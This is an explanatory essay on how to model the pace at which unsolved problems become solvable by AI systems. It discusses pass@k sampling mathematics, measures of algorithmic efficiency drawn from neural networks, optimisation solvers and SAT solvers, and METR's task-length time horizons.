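# Modelling How Fast Unsolved Problems Become Solvable by AI, and Measuring How Hard Problems Are

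## What does it mean for a problem to become solvable by AI?

A progress model describes quantitatively how AI capabilities change over time and with inputs such as computing power, data and research. People build these models to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in a few years, and at what cost. Most of them track quantities that are already measured, such as the size of training runs, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, or scores on tests that current systems partly pass. A problem that no system can solve adds nothing to those numbers until one solves it. Researchers have not settled whether, or how, a progress model should count that first solution as a separate event.

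A problem is a question to answer or a goal to reach. A task is a problem prepared for a system to attempt, with instructions, tools, a limit on time or money, and a rule for scoring the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, so that different systems can be compared. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a catalogue kept for the digital-rights group EFF, made similar distinctions. It treated image classification as a problem, the ImageNet photograph collection as one way to measure progress on it, and a particular program's score on a particular date as a measurement. Eckersley and Nasser expected some problems to start out with no way of measuring progress, and benchmarks can't cover such problems until someone finds a way to score them.

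Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that the largest training runs up to 2025 probably used more than 10^26 operations, and that the compute used to train the biggest models was growing about fivefold a year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, describe a scaling law as a plot of performance against training compute. For language models, this curve is very regular over many orders of magnitude. Performance here usually means the loss, which is roughly how badly the model predicts the next word. A smooth loss curve does not show when AI will be able to solve a particular problem, and Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge.

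### Four kinds of unsolvable

Some problems are uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can solve them on any machine in any amount of time. The standard example is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Solving it would require a single program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop, and no such program can exist. The proof rules out only a general solution, so a person or system may still settle particular cases.

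Other problems are computable but intractable. A procedure for solving them exists, but every such procedure needs more steps than a physical machine could carry out. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 100 discs takes at least 2^100 − 1 moves, about 1.27 × 10^30, and a machine listing a billion moves a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. Many problems are called intractable only because the known methods are bad. Hernandez and Brown point out that, over a long enough period, algorithmic progress replaces brute-force search with methods of a lower complexity class (roughly, methods for which the number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem), and that many capabilities depend on such progress. If such a method is found for a problem, the problem was never intractable in the strict sense.

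Then there are problems that are solvable in principle but beyond present systems. In 2017 Eckersley and Nasser called the writing of computer programs from ordinary-language specifications "a very unsolved problem". Human programmers did it for a living, so the obstacle lay in the machines of the day. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues could list writing and debugging code, for narrow and well-defined tasks, among the things that most experts agree AI systems can do. That is about as clear a case as one finds of a newly solvable problem, meaning one that no AI system could solve at an earlier date and that at least one now can. (Strictly, the definition asks for the same tasks under the same conditions at both dates, which two surveys nine years apart do not supply.)

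The remaining possibility is that nobody has tried hard enough. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, competitive-programming problems from the CodeContests dataset. It solved 0.02% of them with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. Someone who saw only the single-attempt score might have thought nearly all of that 7.1% were too hard for the model. More attempts don't always help. Models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the problems with the same number of attempts, perhaps because they had seen less code in training. When AI fails to solve one of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the reason may also be too little effort, since teams attempt these problems on very different budgets.

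Better AI by itself can make it possible to solve a problem that earlier systems failed on, and it can make a serious attempt cheap enough for someone to make. It cannot make the halting problem computable or reduce the minimum number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi.

### System, budget and success rate

A problem is solvable by AI, in a testable sense, when a specified system solves it within a specified budget at a specified success rate. The term means little if any of these three is left unspecified.

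The budget is the easiest part of the definition to overlook. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives a non-zero probability to every possible string of text will, with unlimited attempts, produce a correct answer to every problem that has one. Without a limit on attempts, then, even rather poor systems can "solve" every question with a written answer. A limit lets us distinguish problems that are beyond present systems from problems that only need more attempts, but where the line falls depends on how much somebody is willing to spend.

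An AI system includes more than a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with an interface, web access and other components. Developers also add scaffolding, software that helps a model plan and use tools. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, treat the chance of success as a property of the whole procedure, including the test setup, so a different length limit, answer extractor or scoring program gives a different number.

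Changing the required success rate can affect which problems count as solvable by AI as much as years of research do. According to Bengio and colleagues, the most capable systems in 2025 reached 50% success on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. This roughly fivefold difference in task length comes entirely from the choice of success rate.

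### What repeated attempts can do

Suppose a system has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of solving the problem. The same system needs 1,609 attempts for an 80% chance and 4,603 for a 99% chance.

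The share of a benchmark that a system solves within k attempts per problem is called pass@k, or coverage. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the average, over the problems, of each problem's chance of being solved within k attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average p into the single-problem formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, overstates the share solved whenever p differs from problem to problem. Take 100 problems, 50 with p = 0.002 and 50 with p = 0. The average p is 0.001, so the formula gives 63 solved after 1,000 attempts per problem and practically all 100 after 10,000. The correct expected numbers are 43 and 50.

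Real benchmarks have a range of values of p, often with many problems close to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how this crowding near zero affects the share of problems still unsolved as k grows. On any one problem, the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially with k, as the formula implies. Across a benchmark, though, the share still unsolved often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k. (They use minus the logarithm of the share solved, which is nearly the same once few problems remain.) They found both patterns in data from Pythia models on 128 competition-style maths problems, with exponential curves on the individual problems and a power law in the average.

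This happens because extra attempts help with different problems at different budgets. After k attempts, they mainly help with problems whose chance of success per attempt, p, is around 1/k. The system has already solved the much easier problems and still has little chance of solving the much harder ones. Increasing k tenfold brings a harder batch within reach. If the density of problems near p = 0 follows p^(b − 1), then the unsolved share falls as k^(−b), and Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the converse holds under mild conditions. When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that b = 1, the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), which gives 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. When b = 0.3, a tenfold increase in attempts only halves the unsolved share.

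So the share of problems solved can rise steadily with more attempts even when many of the problems are very hard, and a short experiment cannot measure how many of these there are. Singh and Singh show that n attempts per problem determine the share solved only for budgets of up to n attempts. Different distributions of p can produce exactly the same pattern of successes up to that point and then diverge, and adding more problems does not generally help. They measured the resulting uncertainty using data that Brown's group had released, with 10,000 attempts per problem. Given only the information in 16 attempts per problem, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and the benchmark. Forecasts from small samples may still be accurate, but they have to assume something about the shape of the distribution. *Efficient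 Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* tries to make such forecasts from between 1 and 100 attempts per problem.

No number of failed attempts can prove that a system is unable to solve a problem. In the same data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. If its chance of success on each attempt, p, were 0.0001, it would still fail all 10,000 attempts 37% of the time. That many straight failures only put p below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, whereas a single genuine success would prove that p is above zero.

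The formula is also limited by its assumption that attempts are independent. Brown and colleagues kept every attempt separate, and they suggest that a model might do better if it could see its earlier attempts and feedback on them. For such a model, p changes from one attempt to the next, so a calculation based on its first-attempt success rate could be much too high or much too low.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

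Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt that is. For some tasks, a program can check the attempts. Lean, a proof assistant, verifies each step of a formal proof, and unit tests run code to see whether it behaves as it should. Most tasks have no comparable automatic check.

Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on maths problems from the MATH benchmark and raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000. Coverage, which they computed with the answer key, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they picked the final answer without the key, by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers, the largest improvement from any method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts loses a majority vote. Bay and Yearick show that the vote converges on whatever answer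 the model gives most often, so on problems where that answer is wrong, extra attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. Two problems with the same small p can therefore have quite different prospects. More attempts may be enough to solve the one with an easy, reliable check, while the other needs a system with a higher p or a better way to judge its own work.

Checks are also sometimes wrong, which makes the count of unsolved problems wrong too. Brown and colleagues looked at 122 CodeContests problems that came with known-correct Python solutions, and for 35 of them, some of those solutions failed the official tests. In their sample of grade-school maths problems, the only one that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never had marked right in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the key. An open problem has no key because nobody knows the answer, so a proof checker or experts must judge each attempt.

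Building a progress model on this definition of solvable raises three questions. Should the model count newly solvable problems separately, or do measures of efficiency already capture most of what matters about them? How can anyone quantify a problem's hardness, meaning how much ability, time or computation it requires, when p is so difficult to estimate before the first success? And if both questions have decent answers, what still prevents people from building a complete model that links compute, efficiency and hardness to a moving frontier (the hardest level of problem that the best available systems can solve at a given date)?

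## What does a progress model miss if it measures only efficiency?

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Computer scientists have long compared algorithms this way. To sort a list of n items, quicksort takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n log n, while many other methods take a number proportional to n². Neural network tasks have no measure of difficulty comparable to the length of a list, so researchers usually report higher scores and ignore how much computation they took. In a 2020 study, Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, instead fixed the score and worked out how much training compute each newer network needed to reach it.

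The score came from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet is the share of photographs for which the right label is among a network's five best guesses, and Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet reached 79.1%. For 15 later networks, trained on the same photographs, they calculated the compute spent up to the point where each network matched that figure. This is the number of operations per photograph, times the number of photographs in the training set, times the number of passes through the set. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per photograph. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of photographs cancels out, which leaves

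(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

Training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, and Hernandez and Brown estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months. At the original Moore's law rate of doubling every two years, hardware would have improved by a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

Hernandez and Brown then combined the gain in algorithmic efficiency with the growth in compute. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the most efficient network of 2018 needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. This figure estimates how much more compute it would have taken to reach 2018's capabilities by scaling up 2012 models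 with more data, more parameters and some tuning, but no new ideas. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their study.

### The gain before the first measurement

Hernandez and Brown thought that both the 44 and the 25 were probably too low. Their measurement begins with AlexNet's training run, and no earlier system had performed as well as AlexNet. An earlier system might have matched it with enough extra compute, perhaps a huge amount, and whatever compute AlexNet saved by comparison is algorithmic progress too. The 44-fold figure leaves out that progress because nobody ever trained an earlier system to AlexNet's level.

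They imagine scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games, until it could play Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo. They think this could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. In their discussion of effective compute, they suggest that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold gain in efficiency or more. These are guesses, and nobody ran the experiment. But even a 100-fold gain is 6.6 doublings, which at 16 months each would amount to almost nine years of progress at the measured rate.

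Hernandez and Brown also make a more general argument. Measured from brute-force search, the progress that first made a capability possible amounts to a vastly larger factor than any later saving. They say this lends some support to the idea that efficiency often improves faster before a capability appears than afterwards. That support seems fairly weak to the extent that it rests on totals, because the earlier period is also much longer. A gain of 10^24 over 60 years is one doubling about every nine months, which is faster than one every 16 months, but by much less than the totals suggest.

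VGG-11, an early successor to AlexNet in the study's data, needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach 79.1%, so on this measure it was a step backwards. But it went on to reach 86.8%, well above AlexNet's best result. In the blog post that accompanied the study, OpenAI compared progress in AI to the "tick-tock" cycle of chip manufacturers, because a new capability usually takes a lot of compute to obtain and refined versions then need much less. An efficiency measure with a fixed target records only the refinement. OpenAI wrote that an algorithmic breakthrough may have reduced the compute needed for a new capability from "totally infeasible" to "merely high", and that new capabilities generally make up a larger share of conceptual progress than the measured efficiency gains do.

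Hernandez went a little further in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He agreed that the 25-fold figure was "more like a floor", and said it might sometimes be too low by a factor of 100 or 1,000. He said some older systems keep improving smoothly as they get more compute, while others "fall off a cliff" and would not reach a certain level even with astronomical amounts of it. He did not think a model of progress could ignore this possibility.

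The same interview also contains a reason for doubt. Before measuring efficiency, Hernandez had held a simple view that compute was the main driver of progress from the 1960s to 2012. In this view, the ingredients of AlexNet, such as convolutional networks and the standard method of training them, were "just kind of waiting for compute" for a decade or two. If that is right, much of what made AlexNet possible was faster hardware, which a progress model already counts under physical compute. Adding a further factor of 100 for the breakthrough would count some of it twice. So a newly solvable problem does not by itself show that algorithms improved. Someone would have to run the older methods at the newer scale to find out how much of the progress came from algorithms and how much from hardware.

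### What happens when the old method never finishes

Researchers can do something close to that experiment with optimisation software, because old versions often still run on new machines. A linear program is the problem of finding the best values for a set of quantities, such as the output of several factories, when the goal and all the limits are expressed as weighted sums of those quantities. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers. Companies have sold solvers, the software for these problems, for decades, and their customers care a lot about speed.

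In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) estimates that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made one linear-programming code about 3,300 times faster, while machines became about 1,600 times faster. He recalls that in the 1980s people in the field generally thought such codes had reached maturity. Bixby also tested successive solvers on 1,892 mixed-integer problems from industry and academia, using the same hardware. Hernandez and Brown plotted the results by release date and found that speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years.

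This test had a time limit of 30,000 seconds per problem, a little over eight hours. When a solver had not found the best solution by then, 30,000 seconds went into the record as its time. Hernandez and Brown point out that early solvers probably hit the limit more often, so the limit made them look better than they were and made the overall gain look smaller. (They also mention a possible bias in the other direction: Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, and had an incentive to show large gains.)

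A made-up example with three problems shows how much a time limit can hide.

| Problem | Old solver, recorded time (s) | Old solver, true time (s) | New solver (s) | Recorded gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 300 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 30,000 (limit) | 300,000,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 100,000 |

The recorded data show the same tenfold gain on each problem. But the old solver would have needed about nine and a half years for problem C, so the new one is 100,000 times faster on that problem. Statisticians call the old solver's result on C a censored observation because it is known only to lie beyond a limit. The entry for C in the last column should be "at least 10".

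Even if the true time were known, the overall gain would depend on how the three results are combined. Total time falls by a factor of about 90,000, almost entirely because of problem C. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of 10 × 10 × 100,000, is about 215. If the tester drops problem C because the old solver never finished it, the overall gain is 10. Raising the time limit to 3 million seconds, or about five weeks, would also change the result, because problem C would then show a gain of 1,000.

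Something similar happened with a real production-planning problem that had about 1.6 million variables. Slides from Gurobi Optimization (2015) report that the 1988 version of the solver CPLEX took 29.8 days on it, the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, all on the same kind of computer. The testers let the 1988 version finish and measured a 43,500-fold speedup. If they had stopped it after 30,000 seconds, they would have recorded a speedup of about 508-fold.

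*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares, for each problem, the fastest of several commercial solvers from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, while algorithms had become on average about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. Koch and colleagues warn that these averages considerably underestimate the progress in algorithms, because many problems that the old solvers could not solve in any reasonable time now take seconds. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of the problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of mixed-integer problems, even with 24 hours for each.

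They describe a typical life cycle for a mixed-integer problem, starting with "the step from unsolvable to solved", which they say almost always comes from better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both make the solution steadily faster until people regard the problem as easy, after which further speed-ups come mostly from hardware. So researchers who measure efficiency on an already solved problem will miss the stage where algorithms matter most. If they keep timing the same problem for long enough, they may also conclude that algorithmic progress has slowed, when it has only shifted to other problems.

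Linear programs are different because, apart from some that are too large and a few other exceptions, old solvers could also solve today's problems, given enough time. An efficiency measure may therefore capture most of the progress on them, as long as someone is willing to wait for the old solver to finish. One exception is zib03, a linear program with about 29 million variables that no solver could solve when it appeared in 2008. A run of 139 days succeeded the following year, and modern solvers on a large machine need 16.5 hours, about 200 times less. Koch and colleagues remark that there was "infinite progress in the first year", which seems hard to include in an average. Better algorithms may not explain all of the progress, because the suitable methods needed at least 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had in 2008.

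### Do the largest gains come at the first solution?

Some evidence on this comes from Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) used results from international SAT competitions held from 2007 to 2011, in which the organisers ran many solvers under controlled conditions. She compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. On average, these problems took 19% less time each year. The yearly reduction was 9% for problems that had first taken under a second, 14% for those that had taken between 1 and 100 seconds, and 24% for those that had taken over 100 seconds.

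So the harder problems improved faster, although part of the difference could be chance. A problem that happened to run slowly in one competition would tend to run faster in the next even if nothing had changed. Randomly generated problems gave mixed results. When Grace compared times for each type of problem, the harder types improved more at the 25th percentile but not at the 75th.

When Grace calculated average rates, she excluded problems that timed out so that changes in which problems were feasible would not directly affect the results. This is sensible for measuring speed, but it leaves out newly solvable problems, which matter most here.

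Some older SAT results, which Grace reproduces from the computer scientist João Marques-Silva, show problems going from unsolved to quickly solved within a few years. A problem called pret150_25 was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1994, but took 0.21 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. The speedup was at least 14,000-fold in the first two years and 21-fold in the next five. Another problem, 2dlx__bug005, exceeded 3,000 seconds in 1994, 1996 and 1998, then took 2.9 seconds in 2001. Grace notes that solvers seem to jump from running out of time to finishing in a modest amount of time, and that these jumps are much larger than the improvements in other periods. She also warns that Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast progress, and that it is unclear what hardware was used.

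The same results suggest that the line between unsolvable and solvable is partly arbitrary, because it depends on the time limit. A third problem, bf1355-638, took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times. This is about as large as the minimum speedup on pret150_25, but it does not count as a first solution because the 1994 solver finished within the 3,000-second limit. Under the 1,800-second limit used in another of Marques-Silva's comparisons, the 1994 run would have failed by about five seconds, and bf1355-638 would have counted as newly solvable in 1996.

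The evidence from SAT and mixed-integer programming fits a more modest claim than Hernandez and Brown's. New methods tend to help most on the hardest problems, and the largest gains are often on problems that the old method did not finish within the time limit. Whether a gain counts as a speed-up or a first solution may depend only on that limit.

### How large is the missing gain?

Hernandez and Brown advise caution about estimating the missing factor and multiplying it into effective compute, because the result can be an astronomical number without much meaning. Suppose an old algorithm takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes n³. At n = 20, the new algorithm is about 130 times faster. At n = 100, it is about 10^24 times faster, but that ratio doesn't measure a real saving, because nobody would ever have run the old algorithm on a problem of that size. The useful change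 is that problems of size 100 are now solvable.

No single number describes the gain in such a case. In sorting, for example, an n log n method is about 100 times faster than an n² method for a list of a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a list of a million, ignoring constant factors. If improvements to neural networks behave in the same way, a factor measured on small training runs may be quite wrong for large ones. The 7.5-million-fold estimate has this weakness because it multiplies a 25-fold gain measured at AlexNet's level, which Hernandez compared to the output of a "souped-up gaming rig", by growth in the world's largest runs, so it could be too high or too low.

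Scaling laws offer a better way to estimate the missing gain when the old method improves predictably. Researchers train the old kind of model at several smaller sizes, fit a curve, and extend it to estimate how much compute the old method would need to match the new one, without training a model that large. Suppose an old network's error rate is 20% and falls in proportion to compute^(−0.1). Halving the error to 10% would then take 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much compute. If a new network reaches 10% with the same compute that the old one used to reach 20%, it is about 1,000 times as efficient at that error rate.

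But if the old network's error levels off at 11%, no amount of compute will bring it down to 10%, and the gain is infinite. Small training runs may not reveal which of the two curves is right, which is the practical difficulty with Hernandez's cliffs. Extrapolation works for systems that scale smoothly but fails where the missing gain would be largest. In such cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead of reducing it to one factor.

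Even the observable part of the gain depends on the accuracy target. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the photographs and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the other 28. If its designers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed a minor technical setting, how quickly the newer networks' learning rate fell during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

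However, they were surprised by how little the trend changed when they chose a much higher target. Efficiency in reaching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network that scored 92.9%, doubled every 17 months, compared with every 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy. Efficiency in translation improved much faster, by a factor of 61 in three years. The agreement between the two image targets gives some confidence in the rate at which the compute needed falls after a first success. It does not help with the missing gain, because each series begins with a network that has already reached its target. Neither series shows how much compute an enlarged AlexNet would have needed to reach 92.9%, if it could have reached it at all.

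### Counting solved problems as well as seconds

Koch and colleagues leave the missing factor out of their average because it can be huge, infinite or arbitrary. They point out that anyone can produce whatever speed-up they like by including more problems that the old solvers cannot finish and letting those solvers run for longer. So they report how much faster the new solvers are where a comparison makes sense, and separately report how the new solvers perform on the 149 problems that the old ones never finished.

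Earlier solver studies show how much the second kind of result can add. In one that Koch's group reviews, Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX on the same hardware and found an average speed-up of about 68-fold. Lodi also counted how many of 1,852 problems each version could solve within 30,000 seconds. The share rose from 15.0% to 67.1%, a net gain of more than 900 problems.

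The choice between counting and timing may even affect how important algorithms seem compared with hardware. A 19% annual cut in time, as in Grace's SAT competitions, is a speed gain of about 23% a year, whereas hardware that doubles in speed every two years gains 41%. When Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared SAT solvers across two decades, they counted solved problems instead. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which reviews their study, solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as early-2000s solvers on hardware from 2019. Algorithms had contributed roughly as much as hardware. The periods and the problems differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if timing leaves out part of the gain. (Across all six of the fields she studied, Grace estimated that algorithmic gains were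 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.)

Counts are biased too. Koch and colleagues note that problems usually enter a collection because they were difficult at the time, which leaves plenty of room for later solvers to improve. Solver companies also tune their software on the well-known collections. But people tend not to write down problems in a form that current solvers can't handle, so some of the hardest never enter a collection. Progress can also be very uneven within one collection. Five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when the study appeared, despite substantial effort.

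AI research has a similar selection problem. Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency only on tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where everyone agreed that progress had been large. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the best argument that progress is slow was that researchers mostly measure it on problems that are not the most important ones. If so, the 25-fold figure could be a lower bound for image recognition and still be too high for AI as a whole, though Hernandez and Brown thought that leaving out new capabilities was the bigger error.

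A bare count also gives every problem the same weight. A problem that the old solver would have finished an hour after the time limit adds as much to the total as one that would have taken it a thousand years. To tell them apart, a progress model needs a measure of hardness that does not depend on the old solver's solving time, because nobody will ever know that time for the most interesting problems.

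## Can hardness be measured by how long a task takes people?

Researchers can time skilled people on a problem that no AI system has solved yet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its best-known measure, the time horizon, on how long tasks take people. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can work on its own, and that AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

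### From a stopwatch to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

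METR timed professionals attempting the tasks. They had about five years of experience and knew the field but not the particular project. METR used more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour long. For 21 tasks, METR had no timings and relied on researchers' estimates.

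METR then ran each AI model, with scaffolding, about eight times on each of the same tasks. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as how much faster a program became, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

For each model, a standard statistical method called logistic regression finds the curve that best relates success to the logarithm of human time. The curve has the form

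p = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, T50 is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With T50 = 60 minutes and b = 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is where the curve crosses 80%. (Item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together from who solved what, uses a similar curve, but METR takes the difficulty from the stopwatch.)

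The time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, at least on average. Kwa and colleagues report that the logarithm of this time accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in the models' average success rate.

### A trend that outgrew its tasks

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 frontier models against their release dates. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On average it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because a task suite that happens to be easy for AI raises all the horizons together.

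Growth has since sped up. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. An analysis of that release, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

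By May 2026 the new suite was also nearly too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model solves most of the suite, the task length at which it succeeds half the time falls in a range with few tasks, so a handful of results can change the estimate a lot.

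METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, with new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but the doubling time agrees with the January analysis.

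Models did poorly on the new open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are hard to measure in hours because much of the difficulty is in judging whether the work is good.

### Why do longer tasks fail more often?

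METR's curve describes how success falls with length, but it doesn't explain the fall. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed an explanation, which Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, summarises before offering another. In Ord's model, a long task is a sequence of many short subtasks of equal difficulty, and the system must complete every one of them. The hazard, which here means the chance of failing in the next minute's worth of human work, is constant. Success then falls in the same way as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

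p = 2^(−t / T50)

The 50% horizon is the system's half-life. If it is one hour, the system succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

Hilton starts from the observation that a longer task is also more likely to contain one particularly hard subtask, and he approximates the difficulty of the whole task by the difficulty of that one. Suppose a task draws n random numbers and the AI model draws m from the same distribution, and the model succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the largest of all, so the chance of success is m / (m + n). A model with 60 draws beats a task with 20 draws 75% of the time. If n is proportional to the task's length, then m corresponds to the model's 50% horizon, and the formula becomes

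p = 1 / (1 + t / T50)

This is a Bradley–Terry model, which people also use to rate chess players. It is METR's curve with b = 1, so Hilton's argument predicts the value of b, which METR estimates from the data. When Hilton checked METR's original fits for 14 AI models, b ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged about 0.86.

Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, fits less well. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the 50% horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. The table shows what each curve implies for a system with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

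| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 0.1% |
| Bradley–Terry, b = 1 | 72 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 9% |
| Bradley–Terry, b = 0.58 | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 21% |

Both simple models put the 80% horizon much too high, and matching the reported 27 minutes requires a b of about 0.58. The errors are smaller for GPT-5, whose horizons tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform* as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and Bradley–Terry with b = 1 predicts 34, while the reported values imply a b of about 0.81.

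The test somewhat unfairly favours the Bradley–Terry form. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so some value of b will always reproduce it exactly. A fairer test would use success rates at different task lengths rather than points on a fitted curve. *Research acceleration* gives such rates for OpenAI's own research work. In October 2026, agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the typical length doubles from one group to the next, constant hazard predicts a drop from 46% to 21%, and Bradley–Terry with b = 1 predicts a drop to 30%. The actual drop implies a b of about 0.66. In March the two rates were 23% and 13%, which implies a b of almost exactly 1, while constant hazard predicts 5% for the longer tasks. These values are rough because the groups are wide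 and the lengths are estimates, but constant hazard predicts much too large a drop in both months.

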